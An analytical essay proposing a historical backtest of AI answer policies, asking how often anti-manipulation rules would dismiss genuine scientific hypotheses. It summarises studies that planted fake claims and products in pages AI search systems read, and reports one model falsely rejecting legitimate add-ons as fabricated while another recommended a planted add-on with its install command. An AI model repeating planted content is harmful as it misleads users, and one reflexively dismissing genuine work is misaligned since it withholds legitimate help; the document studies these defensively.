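# Testing AI answer policies on past scientific claims: how often would they have dismissed a genuine hypothesis?

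## What the test measures and where the idea comes from

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and summarising what they find. The companies behind them need rules for handling claims that somebody may have planted online, but such rules can also lead a system to dismiss a genuine scientific hypothesis that most experts doubt. A historical test could estimate how often this would happen. The tester takes a claim from the past, gives the AI system only documents that were public on a chosen date, records how the system labels the claim, and compares the label with what scientists concluded later. The test is a proposal, but researchers have tried most of its parts on other problems.

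The test evaluates an *answer policy*, which is a written rule (or a language model that follows one) that determines how an AI system labels and answers a question about a claim. An *anti-manipulation policy* is an answer policy meant to stop planted or artificially promoted claims from appearing credible.

### Planted claims and the rules against them

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily a claim can be planted in AI answers. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he put a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He placed himself first, citing 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours his claim was being repeated by Gemini, ChatGPT and AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows with its search results), but not by Anthropic's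 Claude. This is about the easiest case there is, because hardly anyone searches for the subject and a single page can dominate it. But Gizmodo also relays more serious examples from Germain's reporting, including AI answers that wrongly described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects.

When Gizmodo's reporter tried the hot dog question later, Google's summary no longer named any journalist. ChatGPT, after some prodding, mentioned Germain's title and attributed it to "a single misleading or humorous source". That was a good answer in this case, but dismissing every claim that has a single source would be harmful in science, because a new hypothesis usually starts with a single source too.

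Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and sites that break its spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. A 15 May 2026 entry in Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes this as a clarification that the existing policies cover AI responses. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) connects the new wording with the BBC's investigation, but also reports Google's position that it was already enforcing these rules. Most of the policy concerns techniques such as hidden text, bought links and pages generated in bulk, so whether a site complies doesn't show whether its claims are true.

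There is some evidence that chatbots repeat fewer false claims when they are more cautious about answering. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In August 2024 chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions on controversial news topics and repeated false claims in 18% of cases. A year later they declined none and repeated false claims in 35%. NewsGuard considers the greater readiness to answer a key factor in the rise. The audit did not measure how many true statements the more cautious chatbots of 2024 withheld.

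### The dispute over the Pravda network

Measuring how well a policy catches manipulation requires deciding which claims are manipulated, and informed people disagree about that. The clearest example is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republishes pro-Kremlin stories. In March 2025, NewsGuard analysts Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. They concluded that Pravda was deliberately infiltrating the material from which chatbots answer, and they counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the false narrative, 48.2% identified it as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive.

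*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit in the Harvard Misinformation Review, reached a very different figure. On 22 April 2025, its research team put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot per city. Of the 416 responses, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the story. Fourteen of those 34 answered prompts taken from NewsGuard, and the other 20 answered prompts that the team wrote to match very specific Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. No response to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. The team therefore blames *data voids*, topics on which little reliable information exists, so that a chatbot with a search engine uses whatever it finds.

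The two percentages are hard to compare because the audit covered fewer chatbots, used a different mix of prompts, and ran some weeks after NewsGuard published. The audit team also criticizes NewsGuard for not releasing the full prompt set or the coding scheme, for using prompts designed to slip past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists flagged claims separately, but outsiders cannot resolve this without the coding scheme. The audit itself used only 13 prompts, and its team calls it preliminary.

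The disagreement about causes is narrower than it looks. In Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, the NewsGuard editor accepts that chatbots do well on heavily reported events and badly where coverage is thin. Her argument is that propagandists look for the thin places, or make them. Her best example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in January 2025. No such instructor existed. Almost nothing online bore the name before, so the invented story had the field to itself, and several chatbots repeated it. The Harvard audit, for its part, grants that people can create data voids artificially. (Sadeghi's article also describes a product that NewsGuard offers to AI developers for this very problem, which is worth knowing when one weighs her account.)

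So the same chatbot answer can count as manipulation or as a gap in coverage, depending on whether the person judging it looks at the intent behind the source or at why the search engine returned it. Before calling a claim manufactured, a tester needs evidence of how the support for it came about, beyond the fact that it appears on a suspicious site.

Chatbots have done better in more recent results, which have prompted a similar dispute about scoring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which researchers from NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted mixed answers as failures, and Google objected that many of these "failed" answers offered useful context and links.

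NewsGuard, the Harvard team and NPR all built their tests from claims they had already classed as false, so a chatbot that replied "this is disinformation" to every question would have scored perfectly on all three. That design was reasonable for studying propaganda, but it cannot show how often a strict policy wrongly dismisses a claim. To measure that, a test must also include claims that deserved serious consideration.

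### Genuine does not mean true

*Scientific consensus* here means the position that most researchers on a question hold and that their field's reviews and textbooks treat as settled. A *genuine minority hypothesis* is a claim that some researchers accept in good faith, on evidence, while most of their field does not. A *manufactured claim* is one whose apparent support somebody produced to deceive, for example through hidden funding, coordinated posting or fabricated studies. The last two definitions concern where the support comes from, so either kind of claim can be true or false.

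| | The field later accepted the claim | The field later rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine minority hypothesis** | A *vindicated claim*. Dismissing it hid something true. | An honest mistake. Researchers had real reasons for the claim and turned out to be wrong. |
| **Manufactured claim** | A true claim with faked support, such as a drug that works but whose maker also paid for invented trials. | A planted falsehood, such as the gummies without side effects. |

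The top right cell probably holds far more cases than the top left, since most ideas that a field doubts are not accepted later. People tend to overlook it and picture only the ignored genius (top left) and the fraud (bottom right). An AI system that calls an idea in the top right cell manufactured has still made an error, because it has misdescribed honest work.

An experiment with fringe physics shows how easily the rows get mixed up. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) customised a version of ChatGPT with ten papers from viXra, an online archive for "alternative" work that is often written by qualified scientists. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative and to give no references that would lead back to viXra. One topic was the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but cannot yet derive from theory.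 They asked both the ordinary and the customised ChatGPT whether the constant follows from the best way of packing objects together. The ordinary version answered that no theoretical basis for this exists, and two physicists scored its answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The customised version said yes and got 0 from both.

The papers here may well be sincere, even though their promotion is a deliberate deception. Collins and his co-authors call the intervention "malign", and they concede that writers on viXra would object, because nobody can rule out that some of the viXra physics will turn out right. They answer that their demonstration works whatever one means by the word. That is a fair answer for their purposes, but an answer policy has to label the claim itself. If it calls these papers manufactured because a third party misused them, it puts them in the wrong row of the table.

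Collins and colleagues also write that experienced scientists know what *not* to read, a skill they learn through years of face-to-face contact with other experts. An anti-manipulation policy is meant to imitate this skill, but it has to rely on signs that a machine can check, such as how many independent groups support a claim or where they publish. A planted claim and a genuine new hypothesis can look alike on all of these signs.

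A *dismissal* is an answer that labels a claim manufactured, fringe or debunked, or that omits it as not worth mentioning. An answer such as "most researchers doubt this, and a few groups have reported supporting data" is not a dismissal, even if it rates the claim as very unlikely. The *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine minority hypotheses that the policy dismisses. The term comes from medical and statistical testing, where a false positive is a result that indicates something that isn't there. The *missed-manipulation rate* is the share of manufactured claims that the policy treats as credible. Neither rate means much alone, because a policy that dismisses everything has a missed-manipulation rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%, and a policy that dismisses nothing has the reverse.

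A tester can use the field's later judgement to place a claim in the right column of the table, but that judgement is much weaker evidence about the row, which records whether the claim was genuine or manufactured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester collects 50 genuine and 50 manufactured old claims, and that the field eventually accepts 10 of the genuine ones and 2 of the manufactured ones. Then 10 of the 12 accepted claims (83%) are genuine, as are 40 of the 88 rejected claims (45%). Acceptance would be fairly good evidence that a claim was genuine, but rejection would lower the probability only from 50% to 45%.

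This is why a tester who has only later scientific judgements to go on should score vindicated claims and say so. The result is a false-positive rate *on vindicated claims*, which is narrower than the rate in the definition. To score the right-hand column as well, the tester needs other evidence that a claim was genuine, such as funding records, internal documents, or data the researchers actually collected.

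### The procedure, with an invented example

Suppose that in the 1990s two plant pathologists argue that a soil fungus causes a leaf disease in barley, while most of their colleagues blame a lack of manganese. The tester picks a past date, say 1 January 1998, as the *time slice*, and assembles an *evidence pack*, a fixed set of documents that were all public by that date. The pack holds three papers by the two pathologists, a review that finds the idea implausible, an article in a farming magazine, and an enthusiastic press release from a company that sells fungicide. The policy under test labels a claim fringe unless three independent groups have reported data in its favour. The pack contains only one such group, so the policy labels the claim fringe, which counts as a dismissal. The tester then looks up the *verdict*, meaning the later scientific judgement together with its date and the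 sources that establish it, and finds that by 2009 the field's reviews accept the fungus as the cause. The policy has therefore dismissed a vindicated claim, and if it dismisses 7 out of 20 such claims, its false-positive rate on vindicated claims is 35%. The tester also runs the policy on a set of manufactured claims, to see whether its strictness helps it dismiss those.

Information from after the time slice can spoil the comparison. This is called *retrieval leakage* when the information enters through the documents, such as a 1997 web page that its owner rewrote in 2010, and *memory leakage* when a language model picked it up in training. A model trained on text about the barley fungus may give the right answer whatever the evidence pack contains.

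### Where the parts come from

The overall design comes from finance, where *backtesting* means running a predictive method on past data and comparing its predictions with what happened. FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasts, gives a simple example in its article *Backtesting with LLMs*. To test the belief that a company is undervalued when its market value is below ten times last year's earnings, an investor lists every company that met this condition at each point in the past and calculates what holding those shares would have earned. According to the article, strategies that did well on old data often fail on new data because their inventor fitted them too closely to the past, misjudged the risk, or lost the advantage once other traders noticed the pattern. The last problem also applies to answer policies, because people who plant claims can read a published rule and adapt to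 it.

FutureSearch also explains that nobody backtests human traders because a person cannot forget what happened next. Language models are closer to human traders than to a fixed formula, which has no knowledge of later events. A written rule about independent groups can therefore be backtested much like the share-price rule, but a language model applying the same rule needs extra safeguards.

A version of the idea that deals with scientific claims comes from information science. As the essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* recounts, Don Swanson argued in 1986 that the published literature contains unnoticed discoveries because the pieces lie in separate specialties. If one group of papers links A to B, and another links B to C, then a link between A and C is a hypothesis worth checking, even if no author has proposed it. Researchers later built software to search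 for such links, and this work became a field called *literature-based discovery*.

Researchers who built literature-based discovery software then had to find out whether it worked. *Evaluation of Literature-based Discovery Systems*, by Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, explains that this is difficult because a successful system produces knowledge whose usefulness nobody has yet proven. Many researchers instead checked whether their system could reproduce Swanson's discoveries, and declared success if one of its outputs matched. This check relies on a handful of famous cases that the builders already knew. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt followed up in 2009 with *A new evaluation methodology for literature-based discovery systems*. An alternative that became common in the field is *time-slicing*, in which the system gets only the literature from before a cut-off date and the evaluator checks its proposed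 links against later publications. This works on many cases at once and needs no list of famous discoveries. However, two terms can appear together in later papers for trivial reasons, so a match does not show that the link was important, or even correct.

Time-slicing scores the ideas a system *proposes*. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for systems that judge other people's ideas, which is closer to what an answer policy does. Each item consists of the evidence available up to a time *t*₀, a question, and an outcome that became visible at a later time *t*₁. The model works offline with a fixed set of files, so it cannot look up the outcome. In one task, it sees papers from three language-technology conferences between 2021 and 2024, with their citation counts, and must say which of four papers from 2025 will be cited most. Other tasks ask which papers won awards,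 what a given professor went on to study, and how well AI models score on technical benchmarks. Across more than 30,000 items, AI agents that could take more steps generally did better, while the benefit of giving a model tools depended heavily on the task.

The historical test can use almost the same structure. The time slice is *t*₀, the evidence pack is the frozen evidence, and the verdict replaces the citation count as the outcome at *t*₁. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but the count is only a rough measure of an idea's quality. A paper can gather citations from people who are refuting it. A verdict comes closer to showing whether the claim was right, but it may take decades to arrive and needs human judgement to establish. The benchmark gets its labels automatically within a year or so, which allows it to include 30,000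 items, while a test that uses verdicts will have far fewer.

Nobody appears to have published results from this exact test, which gives an answer policy dated evidence about a contested scientific claim and scores it on whether it dismissed something genuine. A first literature search and a second, smaller check of recent preprints found no examples. The closest work from the second check was *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), which scores the research questions that AI systems generate, not the claims they dismiss.

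## Writing an answer policy in a form that can be tested

A backtest needs a policy that gives a definite answer before anyone looks up the verdict. Most written guidance for AI systems is too general for this. Two people who read "treat weak sources with caution" can expect opposite answers to the same question. The tester therefore writes the policy as a function that turns three inputs into three outputs:

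(question, date, evidence pack) → (label, probability, written answer)

The tester should ask both a direct and an open question about the claim. In the invented example, the direct question is "Does a soil fungus cause the leaf disease in barley?" The answer has to address the fungus because the question names it. An answer to the open question, "What causes the leaf disease in barley?", may not mention the fungus at all, so only this question can reveal a dismissal by omission.

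The date determines which official statements were in force and makes clear that a language model should answer as of 1998, not today. Every policy gets the same evidence pack with the documents in the same order, because order can affect the answer. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, planted fake products in the web pages that AI systems read before giving shopping advice. For electronics and appliances, the fake product appeared in about 13% of answers, averaged over six models, when the planted page came first. It appeared in about 4% or less when the same page was in any lower place.

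The tester counts the labels. The probability is the policy's estimate that the claim is correct, and it records differences that the labels don't show. For example, two policies may both call the fungus claim a minority view, though one gives it a probability of 3% and the other 40%. The probability can also register small movements. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted pages in search results and scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's product on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their most elaborate attack, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product had still moved by at least 0.3.

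The written answer is there because it's what the user reads. A model can return a generous label and then write a paragraph that never mentions the claim. (A simple rule that a person applies by hand produces only a label. In that case the tester should leave the probability blank, since any number would be made up.)

### Labels for truth and for origin

Five labels are enough for the test.

| Label | When it applies, on the date of the test | Dismissal? |
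|---|---|---|
| Supported | The field's reviews accept the claim. | No |
| Contested | Researchers disagree, and neither side clearly dominates. | No |
| Minority view with evidence | Most of the field doubts the claim, but at least one group has reported data in its favour. | No |
| Unsupported | No data worth considering favour the claim. Answers that call it fringe, debunked or baseless belong here. | Yes |
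| Shown to be manufactured | Documents show that somebody produced the apparent support in order to deceive. | Yes |

"Shown to be manufactured" describes where the support came from, while the other labels describe how good the evidence is, so a claim can have both kinds. In the case of the drug that works although its maker paid for invented trials, the tester sets those trials aside, finds that the remaining ones favour the drug, and labels the claim that it works both "supported" and "shown to be manufactured". If the policy allowed only one label, the answer would either leave out the fraud or imply that the drug doesn't work.

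Calling honest work manufactured counts as a dismissal even if the answer adds that the claim may be true.

The label "unsupported" is wrong for every genuine claim in the test, because a genuine minority hypothesis has some evidence by definition. Many other claims have no evidence, and the label is correct for them.

Refusals, which were common in NewsGuard's 2024 audit, need to be reported separately, most simply as a share next to the error rates. If the tester counted them as harmless, a policy that never answered would have a false-positive rate of zero. Counting them as dismissals would mix refusals to discuss a topic with judgements on a claim.

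### Coding a written answer

Suppose the tester asks the open question about barley, with the evidence pack of 1 January 1998, and gets this (invented) reply:

> Most plant pathologists attribute the disease to a lack of manganese, and growers usually treat it with manganese sprays.

Both statements are true on that date, but the correct code is a dismissal by omission. The pack contains three papers with data pointing to a fungus, and a reader of this reply would not learn that anyone had proposed one. A careless coder would record no dismissal because the reply matches the consensus. Adding "one research group has reported evidence for a soil fungus" would change the code to "minority view with evidence", even though the reply would still favour manganese.

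A few rules cover most of the difficult answers:

1. Code what the answer tells a reader about the claim, whether or not each sentence in it is accurate.
2. "There is no evidence" means "unsupported" when the pack contains data for the claim. "There is no conclusive evidence" does not, provided the answer also says that some data exist.
3. A remark about one source is not a remark about the claim. An answer that calls the fungicide company's press release advertising has not called the fungus theory manufactured.
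4. An omission counts only if the question asks about the matter that the claim addresses and the pack contains data in its favour.
5. Ignore any support that the answer invents.

The last rule guards against a problem that Luo and Chen observed. Answers that recommended a fake product used 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases suggesting popularity as answers that did not. Two models wrote that one fake brand was often recommended in technical communities, although none of the planted pages contained this claim. A model could also invent a second laboratory that confirmed the fungus, so the coder has to check the answer against the pack.

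The omission rule will be too strict for some questions, because no useful answer mentions every minority view. A farmer who asks what to spray, for example, doesn't need a literature review. The tester should report omissions separately from explicit dismissals, so that readers who reject the rule can subtract the omissions.

Coding by hand is slow, and researchers have tried two shortcuts. Luo and Chen had a program search each answer for the name of the fake brand, which works well for invented names. On 1,680 answers that models wrote without seeing any web pages, the program raised only five false alarms, four of them because one brand's two Chinese characters also occur together in ordinary phrases such as "sunrise and sea of clouds". Searching for a word would fail on scientific claims, because "fungus" appears both in answers that take the theory seriously and in answers that ridicule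 it.

Chen and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it written instructions on what counts as a recommendation. The judge agreed with a model from another company on every case in a sample. However, when models rated the credibility of their own answers after a successful attack, they gave scores 0.31 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than an outside judge did, so a model should not code its own answers. Coders, whether human or machine, also should not know the verdict, because an omission looks worse to someone who knows that the fungus theory won.

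### Three rules to apply by hand

Simple rules are a useful starting point because they contain no information about later events and anyone can check the result. Each rule below gives one ground for dismissing a claim. If that ground is absent, the tester enters "contested". This default is crude but good enough for counting dismissals.

The *authority rule* dismisses any claim that a named official body denies. Before opening the pack, the tester names one body for the claim and lists which of its documents count, such as guidelines and formal position statements. Remarks by its employees do not count. The tester makes these choices first because someone who already knows the history could pick a body that happened to be right. The tester then finds the latest such document from on or before the date. If it states that the claim is false, or that no evidence supports it, the label is "unsupported".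 Silence on the claim does not count as a denial, nor does calling it "unproven" or saying it "needs more research".

The *publication rule* dismisses a claim as "unsupported" unless it has peer-reviewed support from at least two independent groups. A group counts if, by the date, it has published a peer-reviewed journal article that reports the group's own data and concludes that they favour the claim. Reviews, preprints, conference abstracts and articles the journal had retracted by that date don't count. Two groups are independent if they share no authors or laboratory and collected separate data.

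The *origin rule* assigns "shown to be manufactured" only when documents from the time show hidden funding, coordination or fabrication. The pack must contain a document that identifies who did it, what they did, and which support for the claim it affected. Internal papers, a court's finding, an admission, or a retraction for invented data would be enough, but an accusation or the claim's appearance on a suspicious website would not. The exposed material must also make up at least half of the documents supporting the claim, so that one dishonest collaborator doesn't discredit everyone else's work. This threshold is arbitrary, and the tester should fix it before the first run.

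The rules give different answers for the barley pack. It contains no statement from an official body, so the authority rule gives "contested". All three papers come from the same two pathologists, so the publication rule gives "unsupported". The press release openly carries the fungicide company's name, so the origin rule gives "contested".

In another version of the story, a newspaper prints letters in 2001 showing that the company secretly paid for all three papers. The origin rule would still give "contested" on the pack from 1998, but it would give "shown to be manufactured" on a pack from 2002.

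The origin rule is lenient toward honest researchers, but it also lets through planted claims that nobody has exposed yet. On the day Thomas Germain posted his hot dog ranking, no document showed that it was a plant, so the origin rule would have returned "contested", while the publication rule would have dismissed it.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec leaves open

The best-known texts that govern AI answers are very unlike these rules. The Model Spec, for example, is a long document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises the part headed "Seek the truth together" as saying that models should default to objectivity, be willing to explore any topic from any perspective, and clarify uncertain details. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec lists ways to limit the damage from a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and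 giving users the information they need for their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

These passages seem to favour an answer like "most researchers doubt this, and one group has reported data" over a flat "debunked". They would be hard to reconcile with the authority rule, under which an official denial settles the matter. But they don't specify an official body, a number of groups, or a standard of proof for calling something manufactured. Testers must supply these details to backtest the passages, and two testers who choose different ones could get different error rates from the same text.

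The text of the Spec also changes, so the tester should record which edition was in force. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The August update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Someone who asks "Why does the soil fungus attack barley leaves?" has assumed the disputed claim. A good reply would point out that the claim is unproven, while a reply that calls it false would be dismissing it. The tester should include some questions of this form.

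Users can also change the policy. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, and OpenAI explains that users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines. A tester who asks for "the mainstream explanation only" would therefore switch off the behaviour under test. The preamble sets out the company's goals, but according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* it is not a direct instruction to the model, so a tester shouldn't turn those goals into rules.

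A model may also fail to follow the written policy. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, and they present tests of how closely its models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) checks whether a company's models are consistent with the company's own document, both when they answer and when they judge answers. These projects show that one can test a model against a written policy, but they measure only how well the model follows it, and a model could follow a bad rule perfectly. To separate the two problems, a tester can have a person apply the written rule to the same packs and compare that person's labels with the model's.

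For a language model, the policy also includes its settings and the software around it. In Luo and Chen's experiment, switching off reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B cut the share of answers with a fake product from 57% to 39%, with the same pages and instructions. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Two endorsed fewer planted products than they did outside it, but Gemini 3 Flash endorsed slightly more overall, and 32 percentage points more when the planted page was made to look like an institution's.

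### How defences against planted pages have performed

Both experiments also tested defences, some of which resemble the rules above. They dealt with recommendations of products and services, so the numbers don't carry over directly to scientific claims. A disputed hypothesis may be correct, whereas a fake brand doesn't exist. Familiarity also matters. In Luo and Chen's study, 23% of the models' answers included fake phones and computers, while 82% included fake restaurants. Nobody knows where a half-forgotten scientific dispute would fall in that range.

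Luo and Chen collected ten real web pages for each of 225 products, mostly from Chinese-language searches in April 2026. They replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one, then asked 12 models for a recommendation. They counted a model as fooled if the invented name appeared in its answer, which happened in 43% of cases without any defence.

Luo and Chen's first defence was a *scepticism prompt*, which told models to doubt unfamiliar brands that lacked backing from several independent sources and to give them less weight or leave them out. This resembles the publication rule. Across all 12 models, the fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points. It rose by an average of 24 points in the six closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 40% to 84%. It fell by about 3 points in the six models that anyone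 can download. Luo and Chen think the instruction makes a model engage with a name that it would otherwise have ignored.

Chen and colleagues got the opposite result. They used a defence prompt to tell models to scrutinise sources, cross-check them and watch for hidden instructions. The prompt lowered the share of answers endorsing a planted product from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Luo and Chen also tested Gemini 3 Flash, and their scepticism prompt raised its fooled rate from 13% to 44%.

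Differences in the prompts, the languages or the planted pages could explain the conflict. Scoring may have contributed too. An answer such as "I left out the Lange phone because no independent source confirms it" contains the fake name, so Luo and Chen's program would count it as fooled, and a scepticism prompt seems likely to produce more answers like that. They checked for this problem and found that 99% of 1,154 answers counted as fooled placed the fake brand in the list of recommendations, but those answers came from the main run, which didn't use the scepticism prompt. Someone would have to recode the answers produced with that prompt to find out how much of the 24-point rise is real.

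Luo and Chen also tried two filters that delete recommendations after the model has written them. The *prior filter* keeps a brand only if the same model also names it when it has no web pages to read. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, but it also deleted 68% of the real brands. A scientific version would dismiss nearly every hypothesis that was new to the model. (In a backtest it would also cause memory leakage.)

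The *agreement filter* keeps a brand only if it appears in enough of the ten pages. Its results depend on the threshold:

| Pages that must mention the brand | Fake brands removed | Real brands removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The jump between three and four pages occurs because the fake brand appeared on exactly three. An attacker who planted a fourth page would defeat the stricter filter. Planting more sources also makes models more likely to endorse a product. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two and three planted sources that seemed independent, it endorsed the product in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases, respectively. Repeating a single source made little difference. The publication rule is harder to cheat because it requires separate laboratories with separate data, but, like the filter, it works against anything new.

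The last defence sorted the pages before the model read them, putting publishers with editorial control first, then shops, then sites where anyone can post. Averaged over six models, the fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%, and the method deleted no real brands. The sorting turned 219 fooled answers into sound ones, but also 106 sound answers into fooled ones, because some of the planted text was on pages that moved up. A policy of trusting respectable publishers has the same weakness when one of them publishes a planted claim.

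Chen and colleagues also measured false rejection, the closest either experiment comes to testing whether a model dismisses a genuine hypothesis. They asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations, first with ordinary search results and then with planted pages. With ordinary results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight of the ten and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all ten. With planted pages, Claude refused every time, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fake add-on every time and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score in the main experiment, which counted only endorsements of planted products.

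Ten cases is a small sample, and Claude did not falsely reject any of the 11 other tools the team tried. Its caution also depended on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on could read information but not act on it, false rejections fell from 80% to zero. If models treat scientific claims the same way, they may label a claim about a medicine more harshly than an equally well-supported claim about rock formations. The tester would need enough claims of both kinds to notice the difference.

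## Choosing which past claims to include

A tester looking for old scientific disputes will probably think first of famous outsiders, such as Alphonse Laveran, the French physician who concluded that a single-celled parasite causes malaria. Charles C. Mann writes in Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* that France's leading malaria authority sneered at Laveran, as did Robert Koch, who had discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Laveran's critics also dismissed his later claim that mosquitoes carry the parasite, but both claims were correct.

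We can't estimate an error rate from a list of outsiders who turned out to be right, because they are famous for being right. Most outsiders who were wrong have been forgotten. Statisticians call this *survivorship bias*, the mistake of studying only the cases that passed some selection and treating them as typical.

The list would mislead even a tester who wanted to score only vindicated claims, because it favours the most dramatic ones. Mann argues that science rarely advances through mavericks who overthrow a hostile profession. He thinks this happens mainly in young fields and on politically charged questions. Older and larger fields tend to absorb people with minority views, and those views change as the majority comes to accept them. For example, an approach called S-matrix theory dominated particle physics in the 1950s and 1960s, but other physicists kept working on quantum field theory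 throughout, and the field moved towards them when experiments did. (Mann's piece is an essay, so it gives no count of quiet vindications against loud ones.)

Suppose a field eventually accepts 200 minority hypotheses, 20 after famous fights and 180 with little controversy. A policy dismisses 16 of the famous ones, because official bodies had denounced them, and 36 of the others. Its error rate is 80% on the famous hypotheses but 26% (52 out of 200) overall. A language model's error rate could instead be lower on the famous hypotheses, because its training data includes how those fights ended.

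The tester therefore needs a *sampling frame*, a list drawn up by a rule that doesn't depend on how each claim turned out. For the barley example, the rule might be "every hypothesis about the cause of a crop disease published in three named journals between 1985 and 1995". The list would include the soil fungus hypothesis along with many forgotten ones. Medicine has the best existing material for such lists because there are dated records of what medical experts believed.

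### Cochrane reviews that changed their answer

Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the relevant studies on one medical question. It updates many of its reviews as new evidence arrives, so a reader can compare the reviewers' conclusions from different dates.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used these reviews to test whether language models have memorised outdated medical knowledge. The researchers collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each review's aims as a question and labelled the reviewers' conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 entries, one for each review. 12,122 of the reviews never had an update. The other 4,379 cover 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewed between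 two and nine times each. The answer changed for 512 of those questions, which make up a smaller dataset, MedChangeQA.

| Label | Old answer | Newest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Every question in the table changed its label, so the 237 that started with "not enough information" all ended with a firm answer. This was the largest group, at 46%. The 160 that ended with "not enough information" had all started with a firm answer. The remaining 115 (22%) switched from one firm answer to the opposite.

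This makes MedChangeQA a poor source of dismissed minority views. One of its questions is whether long-term antibiotics help to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for large, properly randomised studies but didn't reject the treatment, and in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. A treatment that went from "refuted" to "supported" seems closer to a dismissed view that was later vindicated, but there can be at most 115 of those, and the published totals don't show how many of the 115 went from "supported" to "refuted" instead. Some of the "not enough information" cases may also qualify, because Cochrane can be undecided about a treatment that most doctors reject. The tester would need other documents to show that most doctors rejected it.

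The 512 questions aren't a sampling frame either, since Vladika and colleagues selected them because the answer changed. The 1,535 questions with more than one review come closer, but their labels need more work. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 random entries from the full dataset and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. The labelling model often confused "refuted" with "not enough information", and a tester needs that distinction to tell rejected treatments from untested ones. The annotators then checked and corrected the labels of all 512 changed questions, but the other 1,023 still have their automatic labels. If 8% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a question with two reviews has a 15% chance of at least one wrong label. Some real changes have probably gone unnoticed among the 1,023.

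### Accepted treatments that failed in trials

A second source starts from beliefs that the medical profession later had to give up. A *medical reversal* occurs when a randomised trial finds that a practice doctors already use is no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. It found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, of which 1,373 tested novel practices and 1,644 tested established ones. Among the trials of established practices, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 went against the practice. Systematic reviews contradicted 19 of those 415, which left 396 reversals.

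In each reversal, the claim that may have been vindicated is that the treatment doesn't help. It counts only if an identifiable person made it before the trial. Herrera-Perez and colleagues recorded each trial's specialty, type of treatment and funding, among other things, but not whether the practice had earlier critics. The tester has to search for critics case by case, and many reversals may have had none.

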